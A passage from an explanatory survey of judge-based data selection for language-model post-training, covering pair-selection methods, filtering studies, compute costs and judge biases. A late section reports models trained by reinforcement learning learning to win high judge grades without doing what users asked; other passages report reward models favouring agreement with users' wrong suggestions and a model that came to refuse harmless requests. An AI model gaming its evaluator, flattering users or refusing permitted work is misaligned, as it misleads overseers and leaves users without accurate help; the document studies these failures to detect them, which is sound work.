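The difference is 2.2 + 1.3 = 3.5 for P over R and 2.3 + 1.3 = 3.6 for Q over R. DeltaUCB therefore selects Q and R, although P has a higher estimate than Q. If the judge gives Q a poor grade, training on that grade lowers the networks' later estimates for similar responses.

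InfoMax, DTS and MaxMinLCB use the same kind of estimates for other purposes. InfoMax picks the pair whose outcome is least certain, while DTS and MaxMinLCB favor the best responses, so they often pair two strong ones. With DPO, all three did worse than random pairs.

### How far the active methods' results hold

The headline scores for the two active methods are probably somewhat too high. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated the selection with five random seeds, DRTS gained 0.114 on average and DeltaUCB 0.101, each with a standard deviation of 0.006. Their reward-model gains averaged 0.277 and 0.282, about the same as random pairs. One likely reason for the high headline scores is that the team tuned three settings for these methods on the benchmark results, while the simpler rules had no such settings.

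Results on other prompts point the same way. The next table gives the mean DPO gains on four sets of prompts.

| Rule | UltraFeedback | Skywork | Both combined | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 0.046 | 0.033 | 0.041 | 0.052 |
| Max-min selection | 0.111 | 0.108 | 0.125 | 0.138 |
| Size-based pairs | 0.137 | 0.149 | 0.145 | 0.124 |
| DRTS | 0.127 | 0.101 | 0.088 | 0.107 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.095 | 0.105 | 0.114 |

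Max-min selection beat both active methods on every set except UltraFeedback. The active methods come close to max-min selection but need only two graded responses per prompt instead of 30.

Changing the training method altered the ranking much more. With SimPO, random pairs gained 0.166, more than max-min selection (0.148) or size-based pairs (0.145), while UltraFeedback's rule and DRTS both gained 0.181. With IPO, another alternative to DPO, random pairs gained 0.123, max-min selection 0.151 and DRTS 0.158. Training on InfoMax pairs with IPO reduced the model's GSM8K score from 0.758 to almost zero. The large advantage of wide-gap selection over random pairs is therefore specific to DPO.

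The active methods reduce grading time but not generation time, because all 30 models still have to answer. On the roughly 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts, running the active selection took 32 GPU hours, and grading only two of the 30 responses would take about 40 hours instead of 600. Including 600 hours for generation, an active method needs about 672 GPU hours, compared with 1,200 for max-min selection. Random pairs need only about 80, since the developer can choose the two models before generating any responses.

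Training DPO on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from an active method gave better results than training it on 60,000 random pairs. An active method would take about 112 GPU hours for 10,000 prompts, not much more than random pairs would take for the full set. Reward models needed about 40,000 pairs, so the saving is much smaller for them.

### DMAPO: keeping 3.45% of the candidates

In *Less Data, Better Alignment*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a much stricter filter, DMAPO, on a model's own responses. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 wrote four responses to each of 13,559 prompts, 54,236 in total. Three copies of Qwen3-8B graded each response from 1 to 10, one for helpfulness, one for factuality and one for conciseness. A fourth copy looked for flaws and subtracted up to 0.15 points from each grade.

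The filter labelled a response good if all three grades were at least 7, and bad if all three were at most 4. It also required the variance of the grades to be below 2.5. This left 951 good and 920 bad responses. The team trained on them with KTO, a method related to DPO that needs a good or bad label for each response instead of pairs of responses.

| Training data | Examples | MT-Bench (out of 10) | IFEval (%) |
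|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 7.41 | 52.7 |
| All candidates | 54,236 | 7.05 | – |
| Random candidates | 1,871 | 7.10 | 52.8 |
| Highest grades for helpfulness | 1,871 | 7.18 | 53.2 |
| Filter without the flaw check | 2,043 | 7.24 | – |
| Full filter | 1,871 | 7.50 | 57.3 |

The model trained on the filtered set scored 0.40 points higher on MT-Bench and 4.5 points higher on IFEval than the one trained on random candidates, which is the right comparison because the two sets are the same size. Random examples also did about as well as all 54,236 examples, so the amount of data did not hold the unfiltered model back. Without a filter, KTO requires a good or bad label even for mediocre responses, which neither label fits.

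Training on the filtered data raised the starting model's MT-Bench score by only 0.09, and this gain depended on the flaw check. Removing the check added back 172 examples and lowered the score to 7.24, below the starting model's. This is a surprisingly large effect for a change to 8% of the data. The score also peaked sharply at the filter's default strictness, falling to 7.25 when about 5% of candidates passed and 7.18 when about 1% did. Changing the judge model or the wording of its instructions replaced up to 29% of the selected examples, but scores stayed between 7.45 and 7.48.

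Strict filtering reduced variety only slightly. Yao and colleagues grouped the candidates into 200 clusters by meaning, and the filtered set covered 184 of them, compared with 187 for a random set of the same size. The share of distinct two-word sequences fell from 0.842 in the full pool to 0.827 in the random set and 0.811 in the filtered one, so about half the loss comes from having fewer examples. But the mathematics score on MT-Bench fell from 6.45 to 5.70, perhaps because the conciseness grade penalised long derivations.

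Results were weaker for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose MT-Bench score fell from 7.85 to 7.80 after training on 1,852 filtered examples. Six other training methods lowered the score further, to between 7.55 and 7.75.

Making the small training set took 13.2 GPU hours (6.4 for generation and 6.8 for grading), and training on it took another 0.6, for a total of 13.8. DPO on 10,000 existing UltraFeedback pairs took 2.0 GPU hours, not counting what it originally took to produce those pairs.

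### UltraMix: combining five datasets

Filtering can also improve existing preference data. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) combined five open datasets into a mixture called UltraMix: the Tülu 3 pairs, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer, a general set called ORPO and a set of code pairs. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model labelled each prompt's topic, difficulty and quality, and a reward model scored both responses. In every dataset except the code pairs, the dataset's chosen response scored higher in only 70% to 80% of cases.

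The first version kept a pair only if the prompt was good or excellent and not very easy, the reward model's ranking matched the label, and the chosen response did not have a low reward. This left 170,000 pairs, 37% fewer than in the Tülu 3 data. The average over 14 benchmarks rose slightly, but the Llama model lost some skill in code and instruction following. Together, the filters had changed the mix of topics. Requests for information fell from 48.6% of prompts in the Tülu 3 data to 28.5% in the new mixture, and reasoning prompts fell from 19.0% to 5.8%.

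The team then added back 17,000 mathematics and code pairs, followed by 3,000 information and reasoning pairs with prompts of only average quality. The table shows two models' averages across 14 benchmarks and two individual scores for Llama.

| Training pairs | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama, HumanEval (code) | Llama, IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 data | 54.0 | 59.6 | 67.2 | 80.4 |
| UltraMix, 170,000 pairs | 54.2 | 60.5 | 65.6 | 79.4 |
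| UltraMix, 187,000 pairs | 55.4 | 61.6 | 68.1 | 80.2 |
| UltraMix, 190,000 pairs | 56.0 | 62.1 | 69.1 | 81.1 |
| Five datasets, filtered only by reward order | 51.7 | 57.8 | 59.1 | 77.6 |
| Five datasets, filtered only by prompt quality | 53.3 | 58.2 | 64.1 | 79.7 |

All eight models that the team trained scored higher with the final mixture than with the Tülu 3 data. The mixture has 30% fewer pairs, which cut training time for the Llama model from 11 to 8 GPU hours. Labelling every prompt with a 70-billion-parameter model very likely took more than the three GPU hours saved, so the benefits are the better scores and the labels, which other developers can reuse.

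Each filter on its own produced a mixture that performed worse than the Tülu 3 data. Because the mixture also includes weaker datasets, this result does not show that filtering did harm. Filtering each dataset separately is a cleaner test. When Djuhera and colleagues removed the pairs with a disputed order from each dataset, the average score rose in all ten cases, by a modest 0.5 to 1.5 points. The cause of the full mixture's larger gain is less clear, because the team added pairs after seeing which benchmark scores had dropped and then measured success on the same benchmarks.

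### Filtered and unfiltered SFT data of the same size

A fair test of filtering for SFT compares the best-graded subset of one teacher's answers with a random subset of the same size. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) did this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the teacher and the older Llama-2-7B-Chat as the student. A judge marked each answer as pass or fail on five aspects, for a total score of 0 to 5, and the student trained on the top 10%, 20% and so on. Training on filtered subsets generally gave better results than training on random ones, though results fluctuated somewhat at middle sizes. Small classifiers built on a 1.7-billion-parameter model selected data about as well as the far larger DeepSeek-V3.

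Filtering helped much less when the teacher models were stronger. *OpenThoughts* (2025), a study of training data for reasoning models, tested several ways to filter question-answer pairs in code, mathematics and science. In all three fields, using no filter worked about as well as the best filter, or better. The choice of teacher made a clear difference, and QwQ-32B was the best in every field.

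In *When Does Generating More Help?*, Guo, Tong and colleagues (2026) used the same teacher model, DeepSeek-V3.1, and the same questions, about 1,800 in mathematics and 2,000 in physics, throughout. They compared the standard procedure, which keeps only correct answers, with unfiltered sampling and several other procedures at the same number of examples. None consistently beat the standard procedure, and the choice of procedure made little difference overall.

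Correctness mattered more for longer tasks. *CLI-Universe* (2026) trained Qwen3-32B on records of an AI agent working in a computer terminal, where automatic tests check whether each attempt succeeded. The model scored 33.4 on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 benchmark after SFT on the 6,000 successful attempts, and 28.2 after SFT on all 10,000.

These results are consistent with each other if the benefit of filtering depends on how many bad answers there are to remove. In the terminal tasks, 40% of the attempts had failed, and a failed attempt can contain many wrong steps. A strong teacher's answers to ordinary questions contain fewer serious errors, and even a wrong final answer may come after mostly sound reasoning.

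Selecting prompts is a separate question from selecting answers. *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) tested five ways to pick training examples by difficulty, and random selection was often the best method. About half of each dataset was enough to match the full set, so outperforming the full set is weak evidence that a filter works unless the filter also beats a random subset of the same size.

In *Data-DPO*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared selected data with a random sample of the same size, using a model that handles images and text. Their method selects examples by combining a quality grade, variety and a measure of how much one training step on an example helps the model. The model trained on the selected 10% of a general dataset reached 102.6% of the performance from full data, compared with 95.3% for a random 10%.

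### Comparing data at equal total cost

A filtered dataset takes more compute to produce than an unfiltered one of the same size, because the developer also has to generate and grade the examples that are discarded. In *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, Yin and Rush (2024) compared selection methods under a compute budget that covered both selection and training. Many of the more powerful methods were almost never the best use of that budget, and methods that needed less compute usually did better.

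Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated this kind of test with up to 5.8 million SFT examples in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*. They estimate that a model with N parameters needs about 2N calculations to process a token and 6N to train on it. Two passes of training therefore take about 12N calculations per token, six times as many as processing it once.

Suppose a developer selects 10,000 examples from 5.8 million of similar length. Reading all 5.8 million with a model the same size as the one being trained takes about 97 times as much compute as the training. If the developer selects a million, reading and training take about the same amount of compute. Selection is therefore easier to justify when the final dataset is large.

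The best method tested, RDS+, picks examples whose internal representations in the model resemble those of a few sample questions from the target tasks. When selecting hundreds of thousands to millions of examples, RDS+ beat random selection by about two points on average while using less total compute. Several other methods did worse than random selection. With 10,000 examples for each of seven tasks, random selection from the full pool averaged about 41, RDS+ averaged 50.5, and two methods based on how well the model predicts the text averaged 38.9 and 30.4.

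RDS+ selects relevant examples rather than the best of several answers, so this result doesn't carry over directly to a judge. Grading also takes more compute. A judge as large as the student that reads five responses four times each uses 5 × 4 × 2N = 40N per token of an average response, excluding the prompt and rubric, while training once on the selected response takes 6N. Grading can still be worth the money if the alternative is human labelling. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model-made preference data at equal dollar cost. The model-made data achieved high win rates for $200 to $400. Human data needed about 100 times the budget to catch up on helpfulness, and it never caught up on summaries.

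### The cost for 10,000 prompts

With 10,000 prompts and five models, the pool writes 50,000 responses. If the judge grades four dimensions separately, this takes 200,000 requests. Other approaches need far fewer:

| Approach | Responses to generate | Grading requests |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on one teacher's unfiltered answers | 10,000 | 0 |
| Size-based pairs | 20,000 | 0 |
| Random pairs with a judge's labels | 20,000 | 80,000 |
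| Five responses, one dimension | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Five responses, active selection of two to grade | 50,000 | 80,000 |
| Five responses, four dimensions | 50,000 | 200,000 |

Prices change quickly, so these estimates from earlier figures show only the rough scale. Grading the 50,000 responses would cost about $460 at the rate Geng and colleagues estimated for Tülu 3's GPT-4o grades. Shi and colleagues paid about $40 for DeepSeek-V3's answers to about 60,000 prompts, so 10,000 unfiltered answers would cost about $7. For $460, the developer could instead buy answers to nearly 700,000 more prompts, if it had that many. Using a cheaper judge or grading only one dimension would narrow the difference.

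### When unfiltered outputs are enough

Grading adds little when one teacher is clearly better than the rest of the pool, since the judge would nearly always pick that teacher's answer. How large the lead has to be depends on the judge. If quality is roughly normally distributed, picking the highest-graded of five responses improves quality over the pool's average by

gain = 1.16 × ρ × s

where s is the standard deviation of quality and ρ the correlation between the judge's grades and true quality. With ρ = 0.8 the gain is 0.93 s. With ρ = 0.37, the correlation with human ratings that *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* found for summaries, it is only 0.43 s. A teacher whose answers are on average 0.6 s better than the pool's would therefore beat selection by the weaker judge but not by the better one. Grading a few hundred prompts, with people checking a sample, is enough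 to estimate both numbers. The lead must be real, because in Li and colleagues' experiments a whole pool beat one large model in 23 of 24 comparisons.

Another reason to skip grading is that the judge is unreliable, which its benchmark score may not show. Melikidze and colleagues tried a reward model that scored 0.839 on RewardBench 2, compared with 0.744 for their usual judge, but models trained on its labels were significantly worse. Before grading everything, a developer can train one model on a small selected set and another on a random set of the same size, and stop if the selected set doesn't produce the better model. For DPO, a cheaper option is to prefer the larger model's response in each pair, provided that the larger model really is better.

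Developers usually don't need a judge when a program can check the answers, as with code that has tests or mathematics with known results. They can still drop the wrong answers, which takes almost no effort and helped considerably in the terminal tasks.

A developer with only a few hundred prompts should avoid filters that discard whole prompts, and should keep several sound answers to each one instead of only the best. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, new questions became more valuable than extra answers to old ones as the dataset grew. Going from 16 to 32 correct answers per mathematics question raised accuracy by at most 2.6 points. Having the teacher invent variations of the existing questions did no better than sampling more answers when both sets had the same number of examples.

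## Errors that selection introduces and how to detect them

Grading removes some bad responses, but the judge's errors affect which responses remain. Random errors make the selected responses look better than they are. Biases fill the dataset with responses of a particular length, style or origin, and evaluating the trained model with a similar judge won't reveal the problem.

### Why the winning score is too high

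Suppose that five responses are equally good and that each score contains an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.3. The response with the highest score is then simply the one with the luckiest error. On average, the winner's score is too high by

overstatement = κ × e² / √(s² + e²)

where e is the standard deviation of the errors, s is the standard deviation of true quality, and κ is the expected maximum of that many draws from a standard normal distribution. For five equal responses, κ is 1.16 and s is 0, so the overstatement is 0.35. With 30 equal responses it is 0.61. If true quality varies with a standard deviation of 0.6, the best of five more often wins on merit and the overstatement falls to 0.16. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described the same effect in business decisions, where the option with the highest estimated value tends to disappoint.

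Max-min selection doubles the problem because the highest score is too high and the lowest is too low. When five responses are equally good, their highest and lowest scores still differ by 0.70 on average, and 76% of such prompts would pass a minimum margin of 0.5. A minimum that works for two random responses is therefore too low for the highest- and lowest-scored of five.

If the winners' margin over other candidates shrinks when someone grades the same responses again, that is a sign that selection inflated their scores. To check, a developer can have a second judge grade a few hundred winners together with random candidates for the same prompts. Because the second judge's scores played no part in the selection, the gap between the two groups in those scores estimates how much better the winners are. If the developer then keeps only the winners that the second judge scored highly, their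 second scores will be too high as well.

Re-grading corrects the estimate but may not lead to better choices. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), Qwen models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept the version that scored best on a small set of questions. The final version's score was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on new questions when the set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the reported gain, though single estimates were still off by about 6 points. Requiring each winner to succeed on a second half of the questions did not improve the final results. A developer who tries many filters and reports the best benchmark score overstates performance in the same way.

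A second judge also helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, convert the average correlation ρ between the errors of n judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

independent judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten judges, made by giving five small open models two prompts each, had an average error correlation of 0.21 and provided as much evidence as about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they provided as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. The error correlation between a leading model and a small open one was 0.07. A smaller second judge can therefore add more independent evidence, although it also makes more mistakes. A majority vote of six leading and five small models was less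 accurate than the three leading models on one dataset (91.5% versus 93.3%) and more accurate on another (71.3% versus 68.0%).

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measures directly how much selection gains:

recovery = (quality of the judge's choice − quality of a random choice) / (quality of the best response − quality of a random choice)

GPT-5 graded four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores, but its choices recovered only 21% of the possible gain. Most of the agreement came from recognising prompts on which all the responses were good or all were bad. Within a prompt, the correlation was 0.27, and 67% of comparisons between two responses were ties. In a separate test with two responses per prompt, asking GPT-5 to compare them directly raised recovery from 21% to 61%.

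### Length, formatting and confident tone

A judge can learn to treat length or tidy formatting as evidence of quality because good answers often have both. The first sign is that chosen and rejected responses differ in simple counts. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text. A difference alone doesn't prove bias, since a better answer may need more words.

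On pairs with a known right answer, a simple test comes from *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026):

length bias = accuracy when the right answer is longer − accuracy when it is shorter

A judge that is right 85% of the time in the first case and 65% in the second has a length bias of 20 points. If the developer has only human preferences, the judge should agree with people about as often on pairs of equal length as on other pairs.

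A stricter test changes the style and keeps the content fixed. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) took correct and incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems, each about 180 words long, and had a model expand the correct ones to about 480 words. An older reward model ranked the correct solution first more often when it was long. Several newer ones ranked it first less often when it was long, probably because their developers had overcorrected for a preference for length. Adding a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers lowered the accuracy of the five reward models by an average of 22.6%.

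Current prompted judges resist most, but not all, of these cues. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested three judges on pairs in which the wrong answer had a misleading advantage. To test confident tone, for example, the wrong answer was made assertive and the right one hesitant. The table shows the percentage of pairs for which each judge chose the right answer.

| Advantage of the wrong answer | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
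|---|---|---|---|
| Greater length | 94.0 | 95.0 | 76.4 |
| Professional formatting | 97.6 | 95.2 | 91.2 |
| Confident tone | 99.0 | 92.4 | 92.8 |
| Invented citations | 78.8 | 71.2 | 51.0 |

Some of these errors may be unrelated to style, because a judge can also get an ordinary pair wrong. But the low scores for invented citations are a concern for any dataset whose candidate responses cite made-up sources.

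Two changes to the prompt helped. Warning the judge about invented authority before it compared the answers raised the three scores in the last row to 90.6%, 82.8% and 74.8%, though a similar warning about length slightly lowered two of the three scores. Having the judge review its first verdict for bias and then decide again raised all twelve scores in the table, including Gemma's score for length, which rose from 76.4% to 91.6%, but it requires extra requests for every comparison. Both changes were tested on questions with clear right answers, so they may help less with creative writing or advice.

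Removing one bias can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every token. The responses got shorter, but the model also became overconfident and gave fewer correct answers to open-ended factual questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same, so a multiple-choice benchmark would not have revealed the damage. Without the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed. Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published remedies, and none came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias rather than replaced it with another.

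The same could happen if a developer balances the lengths of chosen and rejected responses but leaves differences in formatting or tone. The developer can find out only by measuring length, formatting and tone in the trained model's own responses and checking whether those responses are accurate.

### Judges that favour their own or related models

A judge often gives its own answers high scores, but this can mean that the answers are good. In *UDA* (2025), judges scored their own answers on the same benchmark anywhere from 38% lower to 90% higher than other judges did. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used questions with known answers and found that much of strong models' preference for their own answers was justified. The preference was harmful mainly when the judge had answered the question wrong itself.

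Measuring a judge's preference for its own wrong answers requires a control, because a judge that can't solve a problem may also fail to recognise other models' wrong answers. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and measured how much the judge's probability of choosing it changed. On one chat benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own inferior answers an average probability of 39.1%, but subtracting the probability it gave other models' inferior answers left only 6.8 percentage points. For Gemma-2-9B, 22.9 of 43.5 points remained. With this control, about half of the earlier results they repeated were no longer statistically significant.

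Judges can also favour models from their own family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four families compare pairs of responses from all four, dividing one point between the two responses in each pair. A judge's bias is the average score it gives its own family's responses minus the average the other three judges give them. The Yi and Qwen judges both had a bias of 0.076. Yi's responses averaged 0.497 from the Yi judge and 0.421 from the others, while Qwen's averaged 0.620 from the Qwen judge and 0.544 from the others. Comparing each judge's scores for its own family with its scores for other families would have made the Yi judge look unbiased (0.497 against 0.501) and the Qwen judge far more biased (0.620 against 0.460). Across the four families, the bias ranged from 0.034 to 0.084.

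Familiar wording probably explains part of this. The judges' average token probabilities were about twice as high for text from their own model family, and accounting for that difference reduced the estimated effect by 61%.

The sign of such a bias in a selected dataset is an unexpectedly large share of responses from the judge's own model family. Better responses from that family could also explain the large share, which is why the Apertus team couldn't rule out favouritism by its judge. To check, a developer can have judges from other families grade a sample of the same responses and compare how often each family's responses rank first. The simplest remedy is to use a judge from a family that has no models in the candidate pool. But if the best judge and the best response generators come from the same family, the developer has to give up one or the other, and the outside judge will have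 biases of its own.

### Preference leakage and circular evaluation

A judge that never grades its own answers may still favour a model trained on them. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model answered the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and the researchers used SFT to train a separate copy of a student model on each set of answers. The three original models then judged the students against each other.

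The leakage score measures how much each judge favours the student trained on its answers. Suppose a student trained on GPT-4o's answers wins 60% of comparisons with Gemini's student when GPT-4o is the judge, but 40% when Gemini is. Each student's average win rate across the two judges is 50%, but each judge gives its own student 60%, which is 20% higher than the average, so the leakage score is 20%. The table gives the average leakage scores (%) on two chat benchmarks.

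| The two models that wrote the data and judged | Mistral-7B student | Qwen-2.5-14B student |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6 | 27.9 |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4 | 21.9 |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1 | 1.7 |

All the high scores involve Gemini, so leakage depends strongly on the choice of models. In further tests with the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, the score fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when the judges were closely related to the models that wrote the data, and to 2.8% when they were more distantly related. Mixing in data from other sources reduced leakage, but the team found no share of related data low enough to be clearly safe.

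Labels can also carry a judge's preferences. In a DPO experiment where GPT-4o and Gemini only chose the better response in each pair, the leakage score was 5.2%. This is much lower than the score for SFT, but still large enough to change a close comparison between two models. The DPO score is more relevant to a developer who uses a judge to select responses by other models.

The three judges did little better than chance or worse at recognising their students' writing, so asking them is not a useful test. A small classifier, however, identified which of the three students had written a response 82.4% of the time. Rewriting responses before judging them can reduce leakage, but not reliably. In one comparison, neutralising their style reduced the leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0%, and neutralising their formatting reduced it to 9.8%. In another test, paraphrasing made the judge's bias slightly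 worse. Adjusting the judge's scores using a separate set of examples worked best in that test, cutting the bias from 17.8 to 7.3 points.

The final evaluation should use a judge from a different model family than the one that selected the data, as the Apertus team did for its final chat scores. But leading models from different companies share many errors, so the second judge's approval is only partly independent. Ratings from people who don't know which model wrote each response provide stronger evidence, as do results on tasks that a program can check.

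### Models that learn to exploit the judge

The errors described so far come from choosing among existing responses. A model that keeps generating new responses and learning from a judge's grades can also learn to produce responses that the judge wrongly rewards.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used gpt-oss-120b's grades, on a scale from 0 to 9, as the standard for good judgment. They fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 judges on those grades, some to grade responses directly and others to reason first. They then used these judges to train three small models by reinforcement learning and had gpt-oss-120b grade the trained models' responses.

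Models trained with the non-reasoning judges eventually got almost perfect grades from those judges, but their grades from gpt-oss-120b started to fall. Larger judges delayed the decline but did not prevent it. With reasoning judges, the grades from gpt-oss-120b rose as well, which looked like real improvement. But reading the responses showed that the models had learned to get high grades without doing what the user asked.

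The trained models' responses also misled GPT-4.1, a judge that had no part in the training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, it gave one of the trained 8-billion-parameter models a score of 89.6%, ahead of the far more capable Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Rewriting the standard judge's instructions to target the problem did not solve it.

Testing the judges beforehand would not have revealed the difference. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, a non-reasoning judge with written grading guides scored 0.897 for agreement with gpt-oss-120b, and a reasoning judge scored 0.893. Models trained with the non-reasoning judge still got worse by the standard judge's grades.

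Training on stored pairs carries less risk because the model can't generate new responses for the judge to score. Online DPO is closer to the conditions in this experiment. The warning sign is that the training judge's scores rise without a matching rise in human ratings or in accuracy on tasks that a program can check. Stopping training early limits the damage, and people should regularly read some of the highest-scoring responses, since a second judge may be wrong about them too.

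### Prompts and answer styles that filtering removes

A filter that applies the same threshold to every prompt removes a larger share of the prompts that rarely get good answers. Suppose a dataset has 8,000 chat prompts and 2,000 mathematics prompts, and the filter keeps 75% of the chat prompts and 30% of the mathematics prompts. This leaves 6,000 chat prompts and 600 mathematics prompts, so the share of mathematics falls from 20% to 9%.

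The developer can check whether selection has removed too many prompts from some groups by comparing the share kept for each topic, language and difficulty level. Setting a quota for each group restores the balance but may bring back poor answers. If no candidate for a difficult prompt is good enough, getting new answers from a stronger model is better than lowering the threshold.

Selection can remove answer styles even when it keeps every prompt. Fein and colleagues found a penalty for hedged answers, so a reward model will tend to reject correct responses that admit uncertainty. The five reward models also favoured agreement with the user. On questions they could otherwise answer correctly, they ranked the user's wrong suggestion first between 24% and 63% of the time. A filter based on such scores would favour confident and agreeable answers, whether or not they are right.

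To detect whether selection is filtering out hedges, refusals and corrections of the user, the developer can compare how often they appear among all candidates and among the chosen responses. If hedged answers make up 12% of the candidates but 3% of the chosen responses, people should check whether the rejected ones were really worse. The developer can add some of the good ones back, but hedging should stay limited to questions where the uncertainty is real.

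### A short audit

The developer should set the limits for stopping before seeing any results, because a bad number is easy to explain away afterwards. The checks before training need about 200 prompts for which people have ranked the candidate responses without seeing the scores or the models' names.

| Before training | Stop if |
|---|---|
| Compare the judge's choices with people's rankings, using recovery, correlation within prompts and the share of ties | People prefer the judge's choice to a random candidate no more often than chance |
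| Have a second judge grade winners and random candidates | The winners' lead disappears |
| Count length, formatting, hedges and refusals in chosen and rejected responses | One of these features predicts the label, and people don't prefer it when the content is the same |
| Count which models wrote the chosen responses | The judge's own family wins much more often than it does with other judges |
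| Compare the share of prompts kept in each group | A topic or language that the model needs has nearly disappeared |

With 200 comparisons, a 50% preference rate has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the benefit is clear only if people prefer the judge's choice at least 57% of the time.

The checks after training compare the new model with its starting version and with a model trained on a random selection of the same size. Safety needs separate tests for both unsafe responses and unnecessary refusals. Training on pairs of responses from several models can weaken safety without lowering general benchmark scores, and Apertus 1.5 became much more likely to refuse harmless requests.

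| After training | Stop if |
|---|---|
| Have people and a judge from another family compare the models' responses | Only the judge that selected the data sees an improvement |
| Measure accuracy on tasks that a program can check | Accuracy falls while the judge's scores rise |
| Repeat the counts of length, formatting, confidence and agreement with the user on the model's own responses | A feature has changed sharply without a gain in quality |
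| Test harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them | Compliance with the first or refusal of the second exceeds the limit |
| Read the 50 highest-scoring responses | Several of them don't do what the user asked |
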